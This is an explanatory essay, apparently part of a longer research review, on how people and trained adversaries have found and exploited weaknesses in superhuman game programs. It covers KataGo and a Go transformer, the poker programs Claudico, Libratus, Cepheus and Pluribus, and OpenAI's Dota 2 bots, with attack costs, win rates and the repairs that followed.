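Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely on games it played against itself. They estimate that it played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and slightly above them with 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals, losing the other after it misplayed the Flying Dagger opening. The evidence that it is superhuman is therefore much weaker than the evidence for KataGo.

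The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, a cyclic adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The team also built a position on an 11-by-11 board that contained a loop and that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the team swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

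These results show that the weakness does not require convolution, although convolution may still make it worse. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers defended better against the cyclic adversary than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues describe such hybrids as more robust but still vulnerable. They think the common cause may be self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does, or something more general in deep learning.

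### What attack and defence cost

The table lists computing time in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 processor. "Added training" excludes the time used to train any earlier adversary that the team started from. The last column includes that time and compares the total with all the computing time used to train the target.

| Target | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Added training (GPU-days) | Total cost as share of target's |
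|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Updated cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 1,155 | 13% |
| KataGo, Dec 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 1,697 | 6% |
| KataGo, Dec 2023 | Updated cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big-loop cyclic | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 293 | 9% |
| Ninth-round network | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 1,005 | 26% |
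| Ninth-round network | Bamboo joints | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,237 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Updated cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 409 | 467% |

The original attack's share of KataGo's training compute is 10% here, not the 14% Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of that compute. The transformer's figure of 467% is high only because the transformer took just 563 GPU-days to train, and its attacker's total includes 2,223 GPU-days of training inherited from the original adversary.

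*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, says that new attacks took more computing power to find than the attack on an undefended KataGo. That is true of most of the cyclic attacks if you count the training inherited from earlier adversaries. But someone who already has those adversaries doesn't have to repeat that training. Starting from the adversary that beat the May 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 GPU-days, or about ten days on 30 GPUs, to beat the May 2024 network.

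The percentages in the last column also make it look as if defence took more compute than it did, because most of KataGo's training went into learning to play Go. Over the nine rounds of retraining, which allow a fairer comparison, repairing KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the final round, the repair took 85 GPU-days and the attack took 1,005.

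Fixing a known attack therefore takes far fewer resources than finding a new one. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attacker has the advantage, because a defender has to cover every possible loop and an attacker needs only one that works. I think that holds for the contest they ran, in which the attacker could query an unchanging program and play it as often as necessary. A program that changed while the attacker was still learning would be a harder target. The poker program Libratus was repaired overnight during its 2017 match, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying something similar in Go.

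### Can people still win without a computer?

A machine-made attack may depend on adjustments too fine for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine tested this by studying the new adversaries' games and then playing without assistance, as he had before the repairs.

Pelrine mostly could not carry out the gift attack. He beat the December 2023 network when it used a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find what happens next. That requires balancing the value of moves all over the board, which the adversary could do much more precisely than Pelrine.

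The cyclic attack on the December 2023 network was also hard to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits, because he had to fit several awkward shapes together. In the game he won, his final threat against the loop was a natural move for another purpose too, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger. KataGo chose the same losing move with 4,096 visits.

The big-loop attack was much easier. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The hardest part was making the group inside the loop large without letting KataGo invade that group or connect the loop to its other stones. He found the transformer the easiest network to beat, and won against it at 65,536 visits.

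These individual wins came from someone who knows the attack better than almost anybody, so they give little evidence of how often a typical strong amateur would win. None was against the May 2024 network. Still, they show that an unaided human could beat a KataGo that had received a year of loop training, at a setting far above the superhuman threshold. The method had been dependable before the repairs, but afterward it might take many attempts.

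### The position in 2026

In the interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The interviewer describes the original research as a year or two old, so the conversation may have taken place well before publication.

Wu's explanation is that there are too many combinations to cover by hand. A race to capture between two groups can depend on how many liberties each has, which liberties they share, the size of their eyes, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. A loop multiplies the possibilities further. People can often understand the idea after a few examples, but a network seems to need examples of most variations.

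KataGo has changed a lot since the last of these tests. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger type of network that appeared in May 2024, because their software would have needed extra work to run it. KataGo's update log lists two more strong networks in March and April 2026, and by early August the project had released transformer-based networks. *AI Sensei's Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, says the new design misreads complicated fights less often.

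Neither the log nor the announcement includes results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer failed, which is a reason for doubt, but that network was much weaker than KataGo's and had no loop training. My guess is that an amateur who copied the 2022 attack would now usually lose to KataGo, but that a team willing to train a new adversary could probably still find a loop that works.

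## Did professionals find lasting weaknesses in poker programs?

Professionals found weaknesses in Claudico, the first program to play top specialists at no-limit Texas hold'em, and beat it in 2015. They found no lasting weaknesses in its successor, Libratus, which won easily in 2017 while repairing gaps in its strategy every night. In the simpler limit version of the game, researchers have computed a strategy so close to unbeatable that a lifetime of perfect play against it might not reveal a weakness.

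All of these matches were heads-up, meaning they had two players. In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call to match a bet, or raise. Each hand starts with two forced bets, a small blind and a big blind twice its size. Players often measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands. A player who always folds loses half a big blind on one hand and a whole one on the next, or 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

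### Why hidden cards call for random play

A chess program can look for the best move in the position it faces. In poker, the best action also depends on what the player would have done with other cards, because the opponent uses bets to infer which cards the player holds.

In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015) uses a simple example, the clairvoyance game. The pot holds one unit. Ann has a winning hand half the time and a losing hand otherwise, and only she knows which. If she bets, Bob must call or fold. If Ann bets one unit with every winning hand, her average winnings depend on how often she also bets with losing hands.

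| Ann bluffs with losing hands | Bob always folds | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Bob can hold Ann to 0.50 by folding if he knows that she never bluffs, or by calling if he knows that she always does. If she bluffs half the time, knowing her strategy doesn't help him, because he loses the same amount on average whether he folds or calls. Bluffing half the time is an equilibrium strategy. In heads-up poker, such a strategy at least breaks even on average because players take turns in each position.

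Ann wins even more with bigger bets. If she bets n times the pot, she should bluff with a fraction n/(n + 1) of her losing hands, and she wins ½ × (1 + n/(n + 1)) units on average. A bet the size of the pot wins her 0.75 units, and a bet of nine times the pot wins her 0.95. Human professionals seldom made bets that large before 2017.

### How regret minimisation works

Most leading poker programs have used some form of counterfactual regret minimisation to approximate an equilibrium. The program plays against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, for every action at every decision point. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe the version behind Libratus, which works roughly as follows:

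1. The program starts by choosing among its actions at random.
2. It works out what each action would have earned, including those it didn't choose, and subtracts the average for its current strategy.
3. It adds each difference to that action's regret.
4. The next time it reaches the same decision, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regret.

Suppose folding would earn 0, calling −2 and raising +5, and the program chooses each a third of the time. Its average is +1. Subtracting that from each action's value gives regrets of −1, −3 and +4, so it raises next time. The copy it plays against is also learning and will find better replies to constant raising, making it less profitable. The strategy keeps shifting, but in a two-player zero-sum game its average over all the hands approaches an equilibrium.

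### The near-solution of limit hold'em

Fixed bet sizes keep limit hold'em small enough to calculate almost completely. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper, describes doing this with a variant of regret minimisation. The variant never lets regret fall below zero, so an action that did badly early on comes back into use as soon as it starts to do well. After 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers, the program, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which means a perfect opponent would win about one big blind every 1,000 hands.

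Bowling and colleagues illustrate how little that is by imagining someone who plays perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour. This person would play about 61 million hands and expect to win about 60,000 big blinds. But the standard deviation from luck is about 39,000 big blinds, so Cepheus would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing ahead.

The team also put Cepheus online, where anyone could play it and inspect its strategy. Over two years, visitors using 39,564 usernames played about 3.6 million hands, and Cepheus won 17 big blinds per 100. Most visitors left before finishing a 100-hand match, so the team looked separately at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. It ranked them on half of their hands and measured their losses on the other half, to avoid mistaking luck for skill. The top fifth still lost 8.7 per 100, more than the 5 a professional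 typically hopes to win from a weaker player. These figures don't show whether regular visitors improved, but even someone who had learned to play perfectly against Cepheus could have won only about 0.1 per 100.

Earlier limit programs were much easier to exploit than their match results suggested. The University of Alberta's Polaris narrowly lost to professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008. The table compares its exploitability, in big blinds per 100 hands, with that of Cepheus and that of Hyperborean, the university's entry in annual computer competitions.

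| Program | Loss to a perfect opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | 27.6 | 2.6 |
| Polaris, 2008 | 23.5 | 2.2 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 44.1 | 1.9 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
| Cepheus | 0.1 | – |

The 2009 program Hyperborean did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 program Polaris did, although a perfect opponent could have won almost twice as much from Hyperborean as from Polaris. Cepheus plays an equilibrium strategy, so it won little from any of these programs.

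### How professionals beat Claudico

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of chips they have, which makes it a vastly larger game. According to Inside Science, Michael Bowling thinks nobody will ever solve it. Researchers instead solve a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bets some other amount, the program rounds it to a nearby size.

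Claudico, from Carnegie Mellon University, used this approach. In April and May 2015 it played 80,000 hands against four of the best heads-up specialists. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers used each deal twice, with a different professional holding Claudico's cards the second time. The professionals won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Ganzfried, one of Claudico's creators, says this was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also places the result on the very edge of significance.

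Doug Polk, whom Ganzfried describes as the top-ranked player, thought Claudico's biggest weakness was how it rounded opponents' bets to sizes in its simplified version of the game. If the nearest sizes to a 100-chip bet into a 500-chip pot were no bet and a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as no bet one time in six. It then played the rest of the hand as if the pot were smaller than it was.

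In one hand, Claudico folded after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because it was playing as if it had put in about 7,000. It needed roughly a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about 33% against the opponent's actual cards. Each such error was rare, but Ganzfried writes that they could become costly against people who knew about them and tried to cause them.

Claudico also chose the wrong hands for some of its biggest bluffs. When three shared cards are spades, holding a low spade makes the opponent less likely to have a strong spade flush and call. Claudico's simplified game grouped weak hands containing a low spade with equally weak hands that had no spade. Its developers were worried enough to remove the largest bets partway through the match. But Dong Kim, one of the professionals, later told Ganzfried that the players' analysis showed Claudico making money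 from those bets, so the change may have hurt it.

### How much the professionals may have missed

A later test suggests that the professionals found only a small part of what was wrong with programs like Claudico. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced an attack called local best response, which requires knowing how often the program would take each action with each possible hand.

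The attacker first treats all the two-card hands the program could hold as equally likely, then updates these probabilities after each action. If the program would raise three times as often with two aces as with two twos, a raise triples the odds of aces relative to twos. The attacker then picks the action with the best expected result, assuming for simplicity that nobody will bet again. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

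Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer competition, including two of the top three from 2016, using an attack that won more than 318 big blinds per 100 hands from each. All four would have lost far less by folding every hand. In matches among the top three programs, the winners' margins had been less than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Treating similar hands as identical caused more of the weakness than rounding did. Even when the attacker could only fold or call, it won between 41 and 105 big blinds per 100 hands.

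Claudico used the same basic method as the four tested programs, though it wasn't one of them. The professionals won 9.16 per 100 against it, less than 3% of what the attack won from any of the four. Part of the difference may come from Claudico's more accurate play in the last betting round. A larger part probably comes from the attack's access to each program's exact probabilities, while the professionals had to infer Claudico's from the bets and the few hands they saw.

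A failed attack reveals much less about a program than a successful one. Another program in the study distinguished every hand but used only a few bet sizes. The attacker lost 54 per 100 when it used only those sizes, although an exact best response restricted to the same sizes would have won 9. The attacker won 240 when it could choose from 56 actions.

### Libratus and its overnight repairs

In January 2017 Claudico's successor, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four top specialists over 20 days. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives Libratus's final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. That is a win rate of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly three times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. The result was significant at the 99.98% level, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 23 for the win rate. Libratus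 beat all four players individually, including Dong Kim and Jason Les, who had played Claudico.

Libratus had largely fixed the rounding problem. From the third betting round onward, and earlier in some hands, it built and solved a new model of the rest of the hand during play. The model included the opponent's actual bet and treated every possible set of private cards separately.

Solving part of a hand in isolation can create new weaknesses. If the program assumes that its opponent reached this point with a particular mix of hands, the opponent can exploit that assumption by changing the mix. Libratus therefore let its simulated opponent choose, with every possible hand, between playing on in the new model and taking the amount that hand was estimated to be worth under the original strategy. The solution had to ensure that the opponent gained nothing by playing on. Brown and Sandholm prove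 that if those estimates are off by at most D, the resulting strategy is at most 2D more exploitable than the best strategy the method could have found.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) tested the technique on smaller poker games, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. One refinement accounts for mistakes an opponent must already have made to reach a position with a particular hand, such as not folding a very weak one. The theoretically safe version of this refinement lowered exploitability in every test.

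In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Noam Brown, one of Libratus's developers, says the team gave the four professionals a daily log of the cards Libratus had held in every hand. Players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and divided up the bet sizes they wanted to test the next day.

Meanwhile, Libratus's software identified bet sizes that the professionals used often and that were missing from its original strategy, and it computed replies to them overnight. Like the original strategy, these replies were approximate equilibrium strategies, so the software was not learning how to exploit the professionals.

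The professionals reduced Libratus's lead during the first week, but it then grew until the end of the match. The early recovery may have been luck, because the uncertainty in the final result implies that chance would typically move the average by about 8 big blinds per 100 hands over a quarter of the match. How much the overnight repairs contributed is also unknown, because nobody played a comparable match against a version of Libratus without them.

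*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) analyses why repairs make an exploit harder to use. A player can find out whether a strategy works only by trying it, and each try gives the opponent a chance to learn. Cutting the risk of choosing an inadequate strategy from 10% to 1% takes about twice as many practice games against an opponent that never changes, but about ten times as many against one that can adapt, and the advantage has to last through all of them. The player must also decide partly at random when to stop practising, or the opponent could make its repair just before the next game. These results allow for an opponent that repairs itself at the worst possible moment for the player, whereas Libratus had to wait until the evening.

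### DeepStack and Pluribus

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, solved the next part of the hand afresh at each decision rather than storing a complete strategy for the game. It used a neural network to estimate what later positions were worth. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won about 49 big blinds per 100. This is a larger margin than Libratus's, but the opponents were generally less specialised. The organisers asked each player for only 3,000 hands, and 11 of the 33 finished, so the match was a poor test of whether people could learn to beat it.

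*DeepStack* (2017) proves that the exploitability of its method is at most

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε,

where d is the number of times it solves the game again during a hand, T is the number of calculation steps each time, ε is the error in its estimated values, and k and j are constants that depend on the game. Four times as many steps halve the first part of the bound, but only better estimates can reduce the second. The formula doesn't give a practical figure for hold'em because the constants could be large. DeepStack's developers also tried local best response against it, and the attacker lost more than 35 per 100. That is encouraging, but Lisý and Bowling's example shows that such an attack can fail against a program with a serious weakness.

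With more than two players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy can lose. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one unit. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each breaks even on average. But if two of them always choose heads, whether by agreement or out of habit, the third, still choosing at random, pays two units half the time.

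Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. In the main test, it played 10,000 hands with five professionals at the table and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Its strategy didn't change during the test, and its developers took its fairly steady results as a sign that the professionals had found no exploitable weakness. This is weak evidence, because the professionals had less than a tenth as many hands to look for one as Libratus's opponents had.

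### What professionals learned from the programs

Brown says all professionals now train with programs. Many study with solvers, which compute approximate equilibria for situations the player chooses. The player enters the shared cards, the number of chips, the permitted bet sizes and the hands each side might hold. The solver then shows how often to fold, call or raise with each hand, and the player can compare this with what they would have done.

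Professionals learned from Libratus to use overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Brown recalls that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus sometimes bet all its chips into a small pot. Strong players had associated such bets with bad play, but overbets became much more common in high-stakes games after the match. As in the clairvoyance game, they work only with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs.

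Lessons from one form of poker don't always carry over to another. Cepheus almost never opens by matching the big blind, a play that many experts consider weak. Claudico did so with nearly 10% of its hands, and the professionals' analysis suggested that it made money on those hands. Both programs may have been right, because bet sizes are fixed in Cepheus's game but not in Claudico's.

A player who could reproduce an equilibrium strategy exactly would break even against any program. Nobody can memorise one for a game this large (Cepheus's strategy fills about 11 terabytes), so people learn simplified versions, which have probably made professionals harder to exploit. No comparable public match seems to have followed Libratus's, so it is unclear how much of its lead professionals have recovered.

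Recent work aims to win more from weak opponents than equilibrium play does. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a program to use its record of earlier hands against the same opponent, and tested it on Leduc poker and on Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. In Leduc, the program won 1.16 big blinds per hand with the record and 0.52 without it against hand-written strategies that it hadn't met in training. It came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy.

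Those opponents made simple mistakes, such as raising almost every time or folding too often, and nearly all followed fixed rules. A professional could change style once the program had adjusted, or play badly in small pots to mislead it. Murgoci and colleagues did not test the program against people or against opponents that learn.

### Stratego

Stratego, a board game about capturing the opponent's flag, has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. There are about 10^33 arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in hold'em, so a program can't work through every possibility as Libratus did.

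DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, trained through self-play designed to approach an equilibrium and did not search during games. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert players on the online platform Gravon, which put it third in the site's all-time rankings. This showed that it was competitive with the best humans, but not that it was better than them.

Ataraxos, a newer program that searches during play, has a stronger record. Its developers reported in 2025 that it had beaten Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. The score leaves little doubt that Ataraxos was stronger, but 20 games gave Niemeijer little time to look for a weakness.

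## What happened when the public could play OpenAI's Dota 2 bots?

OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 bots twice. In 2017, visitors to a tournament found three ways to beat a one-on-one bot that a top professional had just called unbeatable. In April 2019, a later program, OpenAI Five, beat almost every team that played it, but one team won ten games in a row by attacking its buildings and avoiding its heroes.

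In Dota 2, a video game that Valve released in 2013, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and makes it stronger by earning gold to buy items. Three lanes connect the bases. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along the lanes in waves and attack any enemies they meet, and towers guard the lanes. The first team to destroy the other's main building, the Ancient, wins, usually after about 45 minutes. A team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess much of what the enemy is doing.

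### The "unbeatable" bot of 2017

OpenAI began with the one-against-one version, in which a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a bot that learned mainly through self-play. Between 7 and 11 August 2017, successive versions of the bot won 27 of 30 games against six current and former professionals.

The first of the three losses was to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight that it appeared to be winning, then restored his health. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but no opponent had bought the wand that early in its training games. OpenAI added early wand purchases to the training.

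Two days later the bot beat another professional, Arteezy, 10–0. He thought that Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, could figure out how to beat it. OpenAI trained the bot further overnight, and the new version beat Sumail 6–0. He called it unbeatable, but then won two of three games against the version that had beaten Arteezy. Three games is a very small sample, but the result suggests that Arteezy may have been right about the version he played.

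OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, and visitors played more than 1,000 games, trying to beat it by any means they could. They found three kinds of exploit:

- **Luring the creeps away.** The player attracted the bot's creeps as they appeared behind its towers, and repeated this with each new wave. Dozens of creeps ended up chasing the player around the map instead of defending the lane, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
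- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, made the player's hero much faster than the bot's at the start. The player could catch and kill the bot early, then use that lead to kill it a second time.
- **Landing early attacks.** The player hit the bot with three to five "razes", blasts that strike at set distances, before it could recover.

The first method avoids fighting the bot. The last takes a lot of skill, and OpenAI says several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 on the game's matchmaking scale managed it. These were excellent players, since 99.99% of players were rated below 7,500, but the professionals who lost to the bot were mostly rated higher. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 1,000 games the visitors won, so it is unclear how reliable the exploits were.

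OpenAI wrote that it could fix these weaknesses much as it had fixed the wand problem, but it reported no such repairs because it had turned to the full five-a-side game. It argued that unusual tactics like these would be a normal part of play in that game, and that a program would have to cope with situations it had never seen.

### The restricted game that OpenAI Five played

OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies it had stopped using. OpenAI also varied the heroes, their items and their starting strength, which exposed the program to more situations, but its opponents were still versions of itself.

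Even the final version played a restricted form of Dota 2. It could use 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player temporarily control several units. Hand-written scripts controlled what the program bought, which abilities its heroes improved, and how it used its courier, the unit that delivers items.

The program received data directly from the game, so it took in everything visible to its team at once, while people have to move their view around the map and click for details. It reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, while people typically take about 250 to react to something they see. Berner and colleagues don't think these differences seriously distorted the comparison.

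The limit on heroes attracted more criticism. During the public trial, a member of OpenAI's team hosted a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where one commenter calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 teams of five, or 0.0037% of the 167,549,733 possible with the full set. Human players must often judge unfamiliar combinations during a game, whereas the program had practised extensively with a small set of heroes.

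OpenAI's evidence on whether the program could have learned the remaining heroes is mixed. In small experiments, using 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%. But when the team tried to expand the main program to as many as 25 heroes, it reached only about the 95th percentile of human players with the larger set before its last big match. OpenAI (2019) suggests that the network may have been too small or may have needed more training on the new heroes.

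### From losing to professionals to beating the champions

OpenAI Five's first major public test was on 5 August 2018, against five players ranked in the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. It won the first two games. For the third, OpenAI asked the audience to choose the program's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose badly. According to OpenAI (2018), the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost.

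The table lists its main matches, from the record that Berner and colleagues give.

| Date | Opponent | Human wins | Human losses | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Aug 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 1 | 2 | Public |
| 9 Aug 2018 | Team Secret | 2 | 1 | Private |
| 22 Aug 2018 | paiN Gaming | 1 | 0 | The International |
| 23 Aug 2018 | Chinese star players | 1 | 0 | The International |
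| 5 Oct 2018 | Team Lithium | 0 | 3 | Private |
| 16 Jan 2019 | SG Esports | 0 | 4 | Private |
| 1 Feb 2019 | Alliance | 0 | 3 | Private |
| 13 Apr 2019 | OG | 0 | 2 | Public |

Team Secret lost its first game in 17 minutes, then won the next two in 49 and 39. The team seems to have adapted quickly, but three games are too few to tell whether it had found a weakness or just played better.

The 2018 program seems to have had a more general weakness in long games. Up to the end of August, all its listed wins took less than 32 minutes and all its losses more than 35. Berner and colleagues write that earlier versions prioritized large fights over gathering resources and couldn't recover if an opponent avoided those fights and got ahead. A human team that survived the first half-hour therefore had a good chance of winning.

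The rules had also helped this aggressive style. Until shortly before The International, each hero had its own courier, which enemies couldn't kill. The couriers kept delivering healing items, so the program's heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. For The International, OpenAI switched to the normal rule of one vulnerable courier per team, although the program had trained with it for only six days. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says OpenAI didn't think the courier change caused the two losses. It blamed insufficient training, software bugs and the program's remaining hand-written rules.

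OpenAI kept training the program for months after The International in August. By October it could now win long games, as two of its wins over Team Lithium lasted more than 48 minutes. The version that played in April 2019 had trained with eight times as much total computing power as the August version, and on about 45,000 years of Dota 2 rather than 10,000. It beat the August version in 99.9% of games.

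OG had won The International in 2018, but Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, notes that one ranking site placed the team about 11th in the world when it played OpenAI Five. OG lost both games, in 38 and 21 minutes. Part of the program's advantage came from how it chose heroes. In the first game, it estimated its chance of winning at 52.8% before OG's first choice and 65.1% afterwards. These were the program's own estimates, but they were based on far more experience with the 17 heroes than any human team had.

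None of the professional teams in the table played a second series against a later version. OG's captain, N0tail, said his team would win at least once if they played five more games, and would win "very very reliably" if they could play 50. He was predicting how quickly people could learn to beat a fixed program, but OG didn't get the 50 games needed to test this.

### Four days against the internet

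OpenAI opened the Arena, its public trial, on 18 April 2019 to find out whether people could exploit the program or otherwise beat it reliably. Irpan had predicted that somebody would find an unusual strategy that worked, because the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. Players traded ideas on Reddit and Discord. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that everyone faced the same version, with learning switched off. Players could therefore repeat anything that worked.

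By the close on 21 April, 3,193 teams had played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some after the teams had chosen heroes but before play began. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

The lower figure may slightly understate the program's strength. People mostly quit games they were losing or expected to lose, so the completed games are probably weighted towards those they had a good chance of winning. They abandoned a few others for technical or personal reasons. Even among completed games, people won only about one in 100.

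The average team played 2.3 games, so most teams had little time to learn. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came in game 459, a little over six hours after the Arena opened. According to WIN.gg, only three teams won any of the first 1,000 games.

If each of those teams had won once, the human win rate was 0.3% in the first 1,000 games and 0.6% in the rest. The increase is only weak evidence that players were learning from one another. Even with a constant win rate, there would be about a 17% chance of three or fewer human wins in the first 1,000 games, and a single team's streak accounts for much of the increase.

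### Who won, and how often

Only 29 teams, fewer than 1% of those that played OpenAI Five, won a game. The winning players were unusually strong. GamesBeat counted 115 of them, with an average rating of 6,500, and most held the game's highest rank.

A few teams were responsible for a large share of the 42 human wins. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that one team won ten games and three others each won three in a row, which would make at least 19 wins, or 45% of the total.

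This count conflicts with the 29 winning teams that Berner and colleagues report. If four teams won 19 games, only 23 wins would remain for the other 25 teams, each of which must have won at least once. GamesBeat's wording could also mean that the team with ten wins is one of the three that won three in a row. Those three teams would then have 16 wins, leaving 26 for the other 26 teams. So the top three or four teams probably won between 38% and 45% of the games that OpenAI Five lost.

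Teams that won at least once won 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat. If that is their combined record, they played about 175 games and lost about 133. Excluding the ten-game winning streak, they won roughly one game in five. Even that rate overstates their strength, because the group includes only teams that won a game. Most of them had probably found a way to make the game competitive or had played one very good game.

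The team that won ten straight games, however, had almost certainly become the favourite against OpenAI Five. A team with an even chance in each game would win any given ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, and there were too few strong teams for luck to plausibly explain the streak.

### How to beat a program that is better at fighting

The team that won ten games relied on split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in several lanes while avoiding team fights. According to ONE Esports, the team's players each took one of the three lanes and refused to meet the program's heroes as a group. This gave OpenAI Five fewer chances to fight large battles, where it was especially strong.

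The players also killed the program's creeps before the creeps could reach the human base. Under a Dota 2 rule called backdoor protection, buildings are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby. The program's heroes could therefore win fights near the base and still struggle to destroy its buildings.

Invisibility let the human heroes escape ambushes, damage a building and leave. Once the Ancient was exposed, the program was slow to defend it, and players who had bought items for damaging buildings could destroy it quickly. As with the creep-luring exploit of 2017, players won by completing the game's objectives, without having to beat the program in a fight.

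Self-play may have left this weakness because copies of a program that prefers team fights seldom attack each other's undefended buildings. The hand-written rules may also have contributed. Heroes generally need special items to reveal invisible enemies, and the program couldn't decide for itself when to buy them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change, but he thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

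ONE Esports also mentions allegations of cheating on the human side. They come right after its account of the Arena's first human win, a 45-minute game by the Thai professional team Alpha Red, but it doesn't say who was accused or whether anyone confirmed the allegations. They are too vague to justify removing any games from the record. If some of the wins were dishonest, the human total would be even smaller, but the ten-win team's method would still matter unless its own wins were among them.

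### What the Arena left open

Brockman said that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that works against ordinary game bots, and the results support him. Thousands of teams had four days to play against a program that did not change, and the few that beat it were mostly expert players using a plan that required coordination. OpenAI Five was much harder to exploit than the 2017 bot, which visitors had found three ways to exploit at a single event.

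But the Arena results also make N0tail's prediction seem more plausible. At least one team learned to beat OpenAI Five repeatedly within days, and other strong teams could have studied its method. The overall win rate is weak evidence of what would have happened next, because it mostly reflects teams that played once or twice and left. In a fair test, the same professional teams would have played the frozen program for several weeks. Other teams might have learned the split-pushing plan, or it might have worked only for a team with unusually good coordination.

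OpenAI ended the competitive project after the Arena. David Farhi, an OpenAI researcher, explained in the Reddit session that the program would fall further behind each time Valve changed the game, and that the team saw little more to gain from competition.

OpenAI also didn't show whether further training would have removed the weakness. In the months after the Arena, it trained a new program, Rerun, from scratch by the same general method, and Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. But Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and people, so these results don't show whether it could stop a human team from split-pushing.

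## Did players learn to beat AlphaStar and later real-time strategy agents?

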